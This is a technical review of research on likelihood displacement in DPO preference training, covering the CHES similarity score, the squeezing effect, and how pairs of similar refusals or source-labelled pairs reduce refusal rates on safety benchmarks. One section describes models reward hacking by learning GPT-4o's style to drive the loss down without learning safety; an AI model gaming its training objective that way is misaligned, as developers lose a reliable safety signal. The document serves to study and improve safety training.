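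To compute the score, a developer runs the model once over each response and sums the hidden embeddings at all positions, which gives one vector per response. The score is the inner product of the two vectors minus the squared length of the preferred response's vector. This subtraction is the "centering". Identical responses score zero, and the score is positive when the dispreferred response's vector extends further in the direction of the preferred response's vector than that vector does.

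The score depends on the model as well as the text, so a developer can't reuse one model's scores for another. Scores may also become outdated as training changes the model's hidden embeddings.

The score also depends heavily on response length. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length 1, a preferred response of 20 tokens and a dispreferred one of 30 would score 20 × 30 − 20², or 200. With the lengths swapped, the score would be 30 × 20 − 30², or −300, even though the responses would be just as similar. Real models are closer to this case than one might expect. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive on UltraFeedback, the dataset of general instructions.

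Razin and colleagues also define a length-normalized score, which reduces the influence of response length by replacing each total with an average over the response's tokens. They used this version for the refusal data.

### Testing the score on general preference data

Because 31% of the coefficients don't fit the simplification, it is unclear whether the CHES score predicts anything. Razin and colleagues tested it on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs from UltraFeedback. For each of the three base models, they ranked the pairs by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained the model on each subset separately, for one pass at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, and repeated each run three times.

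In all three models, the higher the scores in a subset, the more log probability its preferred responses lost. In the subsets with the lowest scores, the preferred responses became more likely. The results were similar with IPO and on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset.

Two other measures of similarity were much worse at predicting displacement. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which earlier researchers had linked to displacement. The other was the inner product of the hidden embeddings at the end of each response. The preferred responses gained probability in nearly all the subsets built with these measures, and the few declines were small.

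This is good evidence that the score can rank pairs by how much displacement they cause. It is weaker evidence that similarity is the reason, because response length also varied with the score. Razin and colleagues note that high-scoring pairs often had a longer dispreferred response, while low-scoring pairs had a longer preferred one. In one high-scoring pair for Gemma, both responses gave instructions for a braid, with 268 tokens in the preferred response and 564 in the dispreferred one. A low-scoring pair for Llama had a 508-token recipe for crab bisque as the preferred response and a 16-token non-answer as the dispreferred one. The researchers didn't include a ranking by length difference alone, which would have been a useful comparison.

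*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cautiously summarizes the result as a sign that similar pairs "might contribute more than others". It also notes that several groups have blamed similar pairs but measured similarity in different ways.

A pair that causes displacement is also not necessarily bad for the model. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) used CHES scores to filter UltraFeedback before training. On two measures of alignment performance, plain DPO scored 9.37 and 16.77, while keeping 90% of the pairs gave 8.13 and 13.91, and keeping 50% gave 6.16 and 11.93. Some of the loss may come from having less data, but removing a tenth of the pairs would not usually lower the scores so much. On general instructions, many pairs that cause displacement seem to teach the model something useful, which fits Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often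 benign in such settings.

### From one word to two refusals

The theory suggests that in the refusal experiment, the preferred refusal corresponds to No, the dispreferred refusal to Never, and harmful compliance to Yes. In Llama's pair about the pyramid scheme, both refusals begin with "I" and end with the same question, so their hidden embeddings are probably similar at many positions. If they are, Theorem 3 gives a reason to expect that lowering the probability of one refusal would also lower the probability of the other.

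The evidence that harmful answers became more likely comes from the refusal experiment, because the theory doesn't establish that they will. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for the change in any other response's likelihood (Theorem 7), but its coefficients can have either sign, and the researchers say it is hard to tell which kinds of long responses will become more likely.

Real refusals can also differ from the one-word case in where the two responses diverge. No and Never differ at the first token, where the model also chooses between no and yes, whereas two refusals that both begin with "I" diverge only later. The probability of that "I" counts equally toward both responses, so it cancels in the margin, and the DPO loss doesn't directly raise or lower it. Yet after training, Llama's answer to the pyramid-scheme request began with an email's subject line. This change at the first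 token must be a side effect of updates for later tokens or for other prompts. Shared unembeddings and network layers make such side effects possible, but the one-word theorems don't describe them.

The theory also predicts only the direction of change at a given moment, assuming very small training steps. The refusal experiment took much larger steps, and refusal rates were measured only before and after training. As the three-word example shows, a preferred answer's probability can fall at first and recover later, so the drop in refusals could in principle be temporary. Razin and colleagues don't report refusal rates from longer runs, which would help show whether it is.

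### The squeezing effect

Three months earlier, Ren and Sutherland (2024) offered another explanation in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracing the decline of preferred responses to what they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of a token that is already unlikely, the softmax function shifts probability elsewhere, mostly to the token that was already the most likely. Nearly all the other tokens become less likely, including ones that training never targeted. The effect is stronger when the dispreferred token is less likely and when the model's probabilities are more concentrated.

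They tested this on small Pythia and Qwen models, with 5,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. During DPO, every response they tracked became less likely, including rewordings of the preferred and dispreferred responses. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the log probability of the model's top choice for the next token at every position in each preferred response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, where log probability fell by 11.90 for the preferred responses and 26.35 for the dispreferred ones, and rose by 5.85 for the top choices.

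This measurement shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but not that any particular response became more likely, because the model's top choices at each point in someone else's text may not together form a response it would write.

Ren and Sutherland also tried a remedy based on their account. They ran SFT on both the preferred and dispreferred responses, so that the dispreferred ones were no longer so unlikely when DPO began. Other responses then lost probability more slowly. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers were judged better than the standard model's 69% of the time by ChatGPT and 60% of the time by Claude.

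Razin and colleagues reply that squeezing can't fully explain displacement. They consider the setting that Ren and Sutherland analyze mathematically, with one-token answers and a hidden embedding that stays fixed while the unembeddings change. In that setting, they prove, the preferred token never loses probability:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi^+ = g\,(1 - \pi^+ + \pi^-)\,\|h_x\|^2 \;\geq\; 0$$

The three-word example shows why. If the hidden embedding is fixed, the initial changes in log probability are as follows:

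| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From pushing Never down | +0.24 | −1.25 | −0.06 |
| From pushing No up | +0.26 | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| Both together | +0.50 | −1.49 | −0.50 |

In the top row, squeezing helps the preferred word, No, because it is already the most likely word, while Yes loses slightly. If No started at only 0.1 and Yes at 0.8, squeezing would hurt No. Pushing Never down would lower No's log probability at a rate of 0.46, but pushing No up would raise it at a rate of 1.46, so No would still gain overall. Displacement in this example requires the hidden embedding to move.

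The proof is sound but narrower than it may seem. In the derivation of Theorem 3, the terms that lead to the CHES score come from updates to the unembeddings and would remain even if every hidden embedding were fixed. A preferred response of several tokens can therefore lose probability even if the hidden embeddings don't move. Once two responses have diverged, training pushes down the dispreferred one in a context where no upward push balances it. Squeezing could occur there and spread to similar contexts in the preferred response.

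The two accounts may therefore describe overlapping parts of one process. Ren and Sutherland take this view in a later version of their paper, writing that Razin and colleagues' conclusions "align with ours well". They also acknowledge that squeezing becomes more complicated when both pushes and whole sequences of tokens are involved. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) goes further and treats "squeezing" and "likelihood displacement" as names for the same phenomenon, although squeezing is one proposed cause of displacement. It attributes the phenomenon to the push on dispreferred responses growing rapidly along directions in which the loss curves sharply.

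The accounts lead to somewhat different expectations about refusals. The refusal experiment used on-policy responses, which are usually fairly likely under the model, so squeezing should have been weak at the start. It could have grown later, because the dispreferred response becomes less and less likely during DPO, which strengthens the effect (Ren, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, 2025). Squeezing should also favor whatever the model was already most likely to say. For a prompt that drew two refusals out of two samples, that would usually be the start of another refusal. The harmful answers to such prompts are therefore easier to explain if training also moved the hidden embeddings, although no published experiment has separated the two causes on refusal data.

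A third account starts from the loss function. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* examines a family of losses that differ in how they penalize a change in a response's probability. If $t$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, standard DPO uses the penalty $t \log t$, which is lowest at about $t = 0.37$. The paper's theory predicts that, under mild conditions, a loss of this kind lowers the probabilities of all the responses in the training data. It also predicts that losses whose penalty is lowest at a smaller ratio are more prone to displacement. The penalty behind SquareDPO, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, is lowest at $t = 1$, where the probability hasn't changed.

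The loss function helps explain why DPO allows both responses to become less likely, but it is the same for every pair in a dataset, so it can't explain why some pairs cause much more displacement than others. In the UltraFeedback test, which used the same loss for every subset, preferred responses became more likely in the subsets with the lowest CHES scores and much less likely in those with the highest.

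## Which preference pairs lowered the refusal rate

On UltraFeedback, the pairs with the highest CHES scores caused the most displacement, so a minority of pairs might also account for the refusals lost on SORRY-Bench. To look for these harmful pairs, Razin and colleagues ranked the refusal data by a version of the CHES score and retrained Gemma and Llama with some pairs removed, with different pairs, or with an extra loss term.

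### Adjusting the score for length

A refusal is often only a sentence or two, while a harmful answer can run to the 512-token limit. The original CHES score handles pairs with such unequal lengths badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose every refusal has 30 tokens, every harmful answer has 400, and the average hidden embedding of a preferred refusal has norm 1. The inner product of that embedding with the average embedding of another refusal is 0.95, and its inner product with the average embedding of a harmful answer is 0.6.

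| Preferred and dispreferred response | Original score | Length-normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, refusal | 30 × 30 × 0.95 − 30² = −45 | 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 |
| Refusal, harmful answer | 30 × 400 × 0.6 − 30² = 6,300 | 0.6 − 1 = −0.40 |

The original score rates the mixed pair as far more similar than the two refusals, only because the harmful answer is long. Anyone who used it to remove similar pairs would remove the mixed pairs first. The length-normalized score avoids this by comparing averages instead of sums:

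$$\overline{\text{CHES}}_x(y^+, y^-) = \langle \bar h^+, \bar h^- \rangle - \|\bar h^+\|^2$$

Here $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the average hidden embeddings of the preferred and the dispreferred response.

Dividing the score by length is sensible, but it weakens the link to the theory. Theorem 3, which describes how fast a preferred response loses probability, sums effects over all tokens without dividing by length. A mixed pair with a long harmful answer could therefore have a low normalized score and still cause a lot of displacement.

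When Razin and colleagues ranked Llama's training pairs by the normalized score, pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

### Training on one type of pair

A ranking can't show that the high-scoring pairs caused the lost refusals, so Razin and colleagues also trained both models only on pairs of two refusals and, in separate runs, only on pairs of two harmful answers. In both cases the preferred responses became less likely and refusal rates dropped, as they had with the full dataset. The paper gives no figures for these drops.

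The runs trained on pairs of two refusals most closely match the one-word experiment with No and Never. No response in the training data complied with a harmful request, yet the models learned to comply. This is the paper's best evidence that pairs of similar refusals can lower the refusal rate on their own.

Refusal rates fell in the runs on two harmful answers, which is harder to explain. By analogy with No and Never, training on two harmful answers should move probability away from both, and some of it should reach refusals and raise the refusal rate.

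The drop also can't have come mainly from the prompts in these pairs. Llama's starting refusal rate implies that 21% to 26% of its prompts produced two harmful answers, and the model probably refused few of these prompts to begin with. For the overall rate to fall as far as it did with the full dataset, the model must have stopped refusing many prompts that these runs never trained on.

Pairs of harmful answers may have lowered the refusal rate because training always favors one of the two answers. Even if that exact answer becomes less likely, the training could make the model more likely to comply in general, and shared network layers could carry the effect to other prompts. Refusals may therefore have declined for different reasons in these runs and in the runs that used pairs of refusals. Even without a theory of displacement, developers have a reason to leave out pairs of harmful answers,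 since half of the training signal favors an answer the model should never give. The result for pairs of refusals is more important because those pairs look harmless.

### Filtering, an SFT term and gold pairs

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies:

- **Filtering:** They kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized scores, about 18 of the 370.
- **SFT term:** They kept all the pairs and added this term to the loss.
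- **Gold pairs:** They replaced the models' own responses with human-labeled ones from SORRY-Bench, which a varied group of base and safety-trained models had written. For each prompt they picked a refusal at random as the preferred response and a non-refusal at random as the dispreferred one, so every pair was mixed.

All three prevented the drop in refusals under DPO, and filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. The changes in the mean log probability of the preferred responses, which Razin and colleagues measured for both DPO and IPO, look very different:

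| Training | Refusal rate with DPO | Gemma, DPO | Llama, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | fell | −59.2 ± 5.3 | −48.1 ± 22.1 | −73.4 ± 11.5 | −65.9 ± 18.5 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | rose | −45.7 ± 2.5 | −27.7 ± 2.7 | −45.9 ± 1.1 | −29.2 ± 3.1 |
| All pairs with SFT term | did not fall | +20.2 ± 2.4 | +28.6 ± 0.3 | +10.1 ± 3.7 | +20.3 ± 3.1 |
| Gold pairs | did not fall | +54.6 ± 3.2 | +24.9 ± 3.0 | +27.4 ± 6.6 | +26.2 ± 3.5 |

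#### How strong the SFT term was

An SFT term gives the preferred response a second upward push. If the term has weight $\lambda$, the rate of change under gradient flow on one pair becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) = (g + \lambda)\,\|\nabla \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x)\|^2 - g\,\langle \nabla \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x),\, \nabla \ln \pi(y^- \mid x)\rangle$$

For DPO with $\beta$ = 0.1, the factor $g$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin grows, while $\lambda$ stays constant. Razin and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and kept the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The chosen weight was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

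Without the SFT term, the preferred response loses probability as soon as the inner product exceeds the squared length. With the term, the inner product must exceed 3 times the squared length for Llama and 21 times for Gemma at the start of training, which helps explain why the preferred responses gained probability. Gemma's training in particular was closer to SFT than to DPO.

The comparison with filtering favored the SFT term in one way, because the researchers chose its weight based on the outcome they wanted to improve. For IPO, they tried weights of 10, 100 and 1,000, and 1,000 worked best for both models. In three of the four combinations of model and loss, the best weight was the highest they tried, so a higher one might have worked even better.

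But the SFT term was also at a serious disadvantage, because it acted on every preferred response in the original data, including the harmful ones. In more than a fifth of Llama's pairs, both responses complied, so the SFT term directly trained the model to give a harmful answer. Judging by the ranking, filtering probably removed most of these pairs. The result shows that filtering beat an SFT term on unfiltered data, but not how well the term would work if a developer first removed the pairs with harmful preferred responses, which requires only the judge's labels.

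#### What was different about the gold pairs

Neither model lost refusals when trained on the gold pairs, and the preferred responses gained probability. The gold dataset contained only mixed pairs and was about the same size as the original. But the gold runs differed from the original ones in two other respects, so they don't show on their own that mixed pairs are safe.

The first is the learning rate. Razin and colleagues used the same stability rule for both datasets, and it gave a rate of 10⁻⁶ for the gold pairs, a fifth of the rate for the original pairs. The original pairs might also have done much less damage at that lower rate.

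The second is the source of the responses. Other models wrote the gold responses, so Gemma and Llama would often have assigned them low probability. A log probability can't rise above 0, so an average gain of 54.6 for Gemma means that the preferred gold responses started at −54.6 or lower on average. A short refusal that a model has just written might start at −20, which leaves much less room to rise. Part of the contrast between +54.6 and −59.2 could come from these different starting points.

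### More refusals despite lower log probabilities

Most of the displacement remained after filtering, which was meant to work by removing the pairs that cause it. The log probability of the preferred responses fell 77% as much as with the full dataset for Gemma, and 58% as much for Llama. Llama's three original runs varied so widely that we can't be sure filtering made the decline smaller. The two declines differ by 20.4, with a standard error of about 13.

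Llama's preferred responses became more likely with the SFT term (+28.6) and less likely after filtering (−27.7), yet filtering increased refusals more. The direction of the change in likelihood therefore didn't determine which model refused more.

Some arithmetic helps to explain this. When the preferred response is a refusal, its log probability is the sum of two parts:

$$\ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) = \ln P(\text{refuse} \mid x) + \ln P(y^+ \mid \text{refuse},\, x)$$

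The first part is the log of the chance that the model refuses in any wording, and the second is the log of the chance that a refusal has exactly this wording. If the chance of refusing a prompt falls from 74.4% to 33.4%, the first part drops by 0.80. Even a fall from 99% to 1% lowers it by only 4.6. Llama's average drop on the full dataset was 48.1, so nearly all of it must have come from changes in wording. After filtering, an increase in the chance of refusing from 74.4% to 95% would have added 0.24, too little to notice beside a drop of 27.7.

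Some of the loss may have been desirable. If these averages cover the full training set, they include the preferred responses that were harmful answers, which should become less likely in a model that refuses more.

The type of pair can still affect which responses gain probability. In a mixed pair, the refusal and the harmful answer usually differ from the first token. The refusal might begin with "I" and the harmful answer with "Subject", for example. The DPO loss then acts directly on the choice between refusing and complying. When both responses are refusals that begin with "I", the loss affects that choice only as a side effect.

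Even after a mixed pair has made the model more likely to start a refusal, the refusal's exact wording can still become less likely. Training lowers the probability of hundreds of tokens in a long harmful answer, and some of these decreases could carry over to similar contexts in the refusal. This explanation fits the invented example, where the original CHES score of the mixed pair was very high, but it is an inference from the theory. Razin and colleagues report only the total change for each response, not the change for each token.

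If this is right, the normalized score was useful on refusal data mainly because it identified pairs whose displacement was benign. On UltraFeedback, the original score predicted how much probability the preferred responses would lose. Success at one of these tasks is only weak evidence of success at the other.

### The effect of a very small dataset

Filtering also made training much shorter. Razin and colleagues don't report a separate number of updates for the filtered runs, but 18 pairs don't fill a single batch of 32, so each filtered run probably made one update, compared with about 12 on the full dataset.

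Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell when the share was larger. At 15%, a dataset has about 55 pairs and takes two updates. Refusals may have fallen beyond that point because too many same-type pairs had entered the data, or because refusals begin to fall after the first few updates, whichever pairs the model sees.

By the earlier estimate, Llama's full training set had at most about 33 mixed pairs, so at least 22 of the 55 pairs in its 15% set would have been of the same type. Refusals still rose, so a developer may not have to remove every same-type pair. Alternatively, two updates may have been too few for these pairs to do any harm.

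A single update could change the models as much as the table shows. RMSProp divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. This average starts at zero, so with the default settings in PyTorch, which the experiments used, the first step moves each parameter by about ten times the learning rate. Later steps are smaller, unless the training code raises the learning rate gradually from zero. The log probabilities changed greatly in the filtered runs, so those models did not keep refusing simply because they were hardly trained.

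The runs on pairs of two harmful answers provide another useful comparison, because they were short as well. The same estimates as before give the following sizes:

| Training data | Pairs for Gemma | Pairs for Llama | Updates | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring 5% | about 18 | about 18 | 1 | rose |
| Lowest-scoring 15% | about 55 | about 55 | 2 | rose |
| Two harmful answers only | 33–72 | 78–95 | 2 or 3 | fell |
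| Two refusals only | over 259 | over 259 | at least 9 | fell |
| All pairs | about 370 | about 370 | about 12 | fell |

Two or three updates were evidently enough to lower refusals with some pairs, so short training did not by itself prevent the loss. But the preferred responses in those pairs were harmful, and training on such pairs may weaken refusals especially quickly. The pairs that matter most to the argument contain two refusals, and every published run on those pairs was several times longer than the filtered runs.

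The evidence that same-type pairs lowered the refusal rate is therefore good but incomplete. Training on them alone lowered refusals in both models, and removing most of them prevented the drop under both DPO and IPO. However, the experiments can't show how much of filtering's success came from choosing the right pairs and how much came from stopping early.

### Runs that could settle the question

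A few cheap runs on the same data would separate these factors:

| Run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| 18 random pairs for one update | Whether filtering helps by choosing pairs or by shortening the training |
| 18 pairs of two refusals for one update | Whether similar refusals do harm as quickly as mixed pairs help |
| The 18 lowest-scoring pairs for 12 updates | Whether the gain in refusals survives longer training |
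| 18 random mixed pairs for one update | Whether the score adds anything to the judge's labels |
| All original pairs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ | How much the lower rate contributed to the success of the gold pairs |
| Pairs of two gold refusals at 10⁻⁶ | Whether responses from other models are safe even when both refuse |

Random mixed pairs would be the most useful comparison for a developer. The judge has to label every response anyway to decide which one is preferred, so a developer can select mixed pairs without computing hidden embeddings. The CHES score is worth computing if it finds better pairs than the labels do, or if the responses don't fall into two obvious types. The refusal experiment doesn't make clear whether either is true. Razin and colleagues say the score's wider usefulness needs more investigation, and they suggest using it to pick distinct pairs from a larger pool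 of candidate responses, possibly written by several models.

### The cost of discarding pairs

Filtering down to 5% discards about 352 of 370 pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* acknowledges that filtering can work better than adding an SFT term, but argues that the discarded pairs may still contain useful comparisons. Its alternative, ComPO, keeps pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference model. To learn from these pairs, ComPO makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update.

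This method targets displacement directly, because a change that lowers the likelihood of both responses doesn't count as an improvement. Its main results are win rates, which measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's, so they don't show how the method affects refusals. The method selects pairs by likelihood rather than by hidden embeddings, so it may not select the same pairs as the CHES score.

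The objection seems weaker for refusal data than for general instructions. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they chose the preferred response in same-type pairs at random, so the preferences in those pairs can't have mattered much for refusals. The greater loss is in the range of prompts, because 18 pairs can cover at most 18 of the 45 categories of unsafe request in the SORRY-Bench release that the experiment used, and the model gets no direct training on the rest.

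A developer can recover some of those prompts by sampling more responses to each one. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, two independent samples include both a refusal and a harmful answer only 9.5% of the time. The chance rises to 34% with eight samples and 56% with sixteen. If the model refuses a prompt practically every time, no reasonable number of samples will produce a mixed pair, so the harmful answer would have to come from another model.

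## Whether more distinct pairs make safer models

Razin and colleagues advise developers to curate data with "sufficiently distinct preferences". An obvious way to follow this advice is to take the preferred responses from a stronger model and the dispreferred ones from the model in training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tried this on six open models, which ended up much less safe than when each wrote both responses itself.

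### Seven sources of preference pairs

The six models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues first ran SFT on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and answers with human safety labels. They then ran DPO on 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Every run used the same prompts, and the responses came from seven sources. Training took three passes over the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate in the refusal experiment.

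The safety test gave each model 100 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. The last column shows the average attack success rate across the six models.

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success, mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
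| Best of several by the model itself | Worst of the same | 16% | 14% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 30% | 22% |
| Human-preferred, from SafeRLHF | Human-rejected, from SafeRLHF | 27% | 26% |
| Best from a pool of the six models | Worst from the same pool | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-4o's response | The model's own | 56% | 54% |
| A larger open model's response | The model's own | 50% | 55% |
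| Human-preferred, from SafeRLHF | The model's own | 64% | 57% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the first, second and fourth rows. All six models were safest when they had written both responses. With 100 prompts, a single rate has a standard error of up to five points, so chance could explain some of the smaller gaps but not a gap of 40 points. The pattern was similar with 10,000 prompts from another safety dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The researchers also used UltraFeedback prompts for DPO and tested the models on general knowledge and reasoning. There, the source of the responses hardly mattered, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 0.56 and 0.58 with every source.

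The safety results include no scores from before DPO, so they can't show whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or failed to make them safer.

The ranking also depends on the judge. When GPT-4o judged Llama-2-7B's responses, attack success was 10% after training on the model's own pairs and 53% after training with GPT-4o's preferred responses. A search for stock refusal phrases gave 66% and 64%. GPT-4o's judgments are more believable because a model can decline without using a stock phrase, but its scores could be harsh. It gave a 5 to one trained model that was asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities and described in general terms what such a script should do, without writing any code.

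### Fast learning from superficial cues

The DPO loss fell to almost zero within the first few training steps when the preferred responses came from GPT-4o, but stayed fairly high and declined slowly when they came from the model itself. Wang and colleagues interpret the fast drop as reward hacking, in which a model satisfies its training objective without learning what the developers intended. They suggest the models learned to recognize GPT-4o's style and wording instead of learning what makes an answer safe.

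A small change in each token's probability can bring the loss close to zero. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the loss on a pair falls to 0.01 once the margin has grown by 46. If the dispreferred response has 200 tokens, making each token about 21% less likely is enough, even if the probability of the preferred response doesn't change. A model could do this by making its usual phrasing less likely, without becoming any more likely to refuse.

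Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to label responses as preferred (1) or dispreferred (0), to measure how easily the two sides of a dataset can be told apart. For the GPT-4o pairs, its scores clustered near 1 and 0 with almost no overlap. For the model's own pairs, the scores overlapped much more. The researchers compared the classifier's loss with the attack success rate across all six models and the different datasets. Attack success was high when the loss was very low, and lowest when the loss was moderate. They call this moderate range a "sweet spot", where the responses differ enough to provide a signal but superficial features can't fully account for the difference. Where the classifier did badly, they suspect that the preferences were too weak or inconsistent to teach much about safety.

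The test shows that the responses were easy to separate, but it does not identify the differences that made them so. High separability is not a defect in itself, because a linear classifier would probably also separate short refusals from detailed harmful answers easily, and that is the distinction a developer wants the model to learn.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the superficial cues directly, using the pairs that set human-preferred responses against the model's own. These gave an attack success rate of 51% before any changes:

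| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Similar average length on both sides | 49% |
| Stray formatting removed | 60% |
| Only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt | 53% |

None of the changes helped noticeably. The researchers conclude that more complex, hidden factors are involved, so the idea that superficial cues explain the result remains a hypothesis, with no specific cue identified.

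### Labels based on the source

How the preferred response was chosen could explain the results at least as well. In the three worst datasets, nobody compared the two responses to decide which was safer. The model's own response was always the dispreferred one, even if it was a refusal. In the four better datasets, a reward model or a person had compared the responses.

The models had already seen 50,000 safety examples during SFT, so they probably refused some of the prompts. Whenever a model did, DPO pushed down the likelihood of its refusal because responses were labeled by source. If GPT-4o had also refused, the pair contained two refusals, the type of pair that lowered refusal rates on SORRY-Bench. If the preferred response gave some harmful help, DPO trained the model to favor that help over refusing. Wang and colleagues don't report how often either happened, and none of their three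 changes to the data addressed the problem.

The two datasets with human-preferred responses come closest to a controlled comparison because they had the same prompts and preferred responses. Replacing the human-rejected responses with the model's own responses raised average attack success from 26% to 57%, so the preferred responses can't have been the whole problem. By contrast, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that, on general tasks, the quality of preferred responses is the main influence on DPO performance and dispreferred responses matter less. In safety training, the dispreferred response determines which behavior the model learns to avoid, so a mistake in choosing it may do more harm.

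Wang and colleagues also describe a version in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's response and the model's own, but they give no safety results for it. Those results would help separate the effect of the responses' source from the effect of the labels. If attack success fell to about 20%, the labels were the main cause. If it stayed above 50%, the superficial-cue explanation would look much stronger.

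Li and colleagues had the opposite problem with the small chat model at Bilibili, which refused too much when they trained it with human-written refusals. A mismatch between sources may therefore cause too many refusals or too few, depending on what the dispreferred responses contain.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Razin and colleagues seem to recommend more distinct pairs and Wang and colleagues more similar ones, but their experiments differed in ways that matter for the comparison.

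The first difference is how often the models refused before DPO. Razin and colleagues started from finished chat models that refused at least 74% of the prompts, so two random samples were usually both refusals. Wang and colleagues started from models that had gone through only a brief SFT stage and had probably learned to refuse less consistently.

The selection rule also made mixed pairs, which contain one refusal and one harmful answer, more likely. Sampling more responses per prompt raises the chance of getting both, and the rule will then pair them if the reward model ranks refusals above harmful answers. Wang and colleagues don't state how many responses they sampled or how many pairs were mixed, but their rule should have produced a much larger share of mixed pairs than drawing two samples from a chat model would.

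The experiments also used different definitions of an unsafe answer. On SORRY-Bench, any answer that gives substantial help counts as compliance, while Wang and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harm score as unsafe. A partly helpful answer could therefore count as unsafe in one experiment and safe in the other. The prompts differed too, since SORRY-Bench includes milder topics such as legal advice.

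Most of the apparent conflict comes from the ambiguity of the word "distinct". Two responses by the same model can share a style and vocabulary while one refuses and the other complies. Such a pair has both the difference Razin and colleagues want and the similarity Wang and colleagues want. The best-performing data in both experiments probably contained many such pairs. Conversely, a GPT-4o refusal and a small model's clumsy refusal differ in source and style, but both refuse the request.

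Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, measure yet another kind of difference. They estimate how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty as it reads a response:

$$I(x, y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt, and $H(y \mid x)$ is the same average with the prompt. The researchers treat a high value as a sign that the model understands the response well, and compare the values for the two responses in each pair.

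One experiment split 20,000 SafeRLHF pairs, half of them for unsafe questions, at the median difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct were then each trained with DPO on each half separately. The pairs with larger differences produced larger margins but slightly less safe models. The Mistral model trained on the pairs with smaller differences scored 1.28 points higher for safety on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, and 4 points higher on the unsafe prompts of XSTest. These gaps amount to about four and eight prompts, so they could easily be due to chance.

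The design is still useful because every pair for an unsafe question contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one, so the split varied another kind of difference while the safety labels stayed the same. The split provided no evidence that making such pairs more different in every respect helps.

| Meaning of "distinct" | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One response refuses and the other complies | Judge's labels | Refusals fell when training used only same-type pairs |
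| The model's hidden embeddings differ | Length-normalized CHES score | The most distinct 5% of pairs raised refusals |
| The responses differ in source and style | Linear classifier | Attack success was highest for the most separable data |
| The prompt helps predict one response much more than the other | Difference in $I(x, y)$ | Slightly less safe models with larger differences |

Training on the gold pairs on SORRY-Bench did not reduce refusals in either model, which is evidence against any general rule that responses from other models are unsafe to train on. The refusals and harmful answers in these pairs came from the same varied group of models, so a response's source predicted its label poorly. Source was also a poor predictor in the pool of 11 models, which led to much lower attack success than the pairs labeled by source.

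Wang and colleagues report neither CHES scores nor the log probabilities of the preferred responses. Displacement may have contributed to their worst results, but the published data can't confirm it. A developer who wants to apply both findings can sample several responses from one model, keep a refusal and a harmful answer, and have a judge compare them.

### A push that fades too early

A DPO loss close to zero is also a problem because the model then learns very little more from the pair. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, trace this to the gradient. If $m$ is the growth of the margin, each DPO update follows the direction

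$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \ln \pi(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales both the push toward the refusal and the push away from the harmful answer, and it shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. Once the loss on a pair has fallen to 0.01, the factor is about a fiftieth of its starting value. If the margin grew because the harmful answer became improbable, the push toward the refusal weakens too, even if the refusal is still unlikely or has become less likely than before.

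The other weakness is that the loss contains only the two responses in the pair. It lowers the probability of one harmful answer but does not directly penalize other harmful answers to the same prompt. Steadily raising the refusal's probability would provide some indirect protection, because raising the probability of its next token at each position lowers the probability of all the other tokens, including those that would begin another harmful answer. This protection fades as the loss does less to raise the refusal's probability.

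Zhao, Cai and colleagues propose an alternative called DOOR, which splits the loss into two parts. One part trains the model to refuse, even after it has written the beginning of a harmful answer. The other lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Because the parts are separate, suppressing the harmful answer no longer weakens the training on the refusal. A version called W-DOOR gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing.

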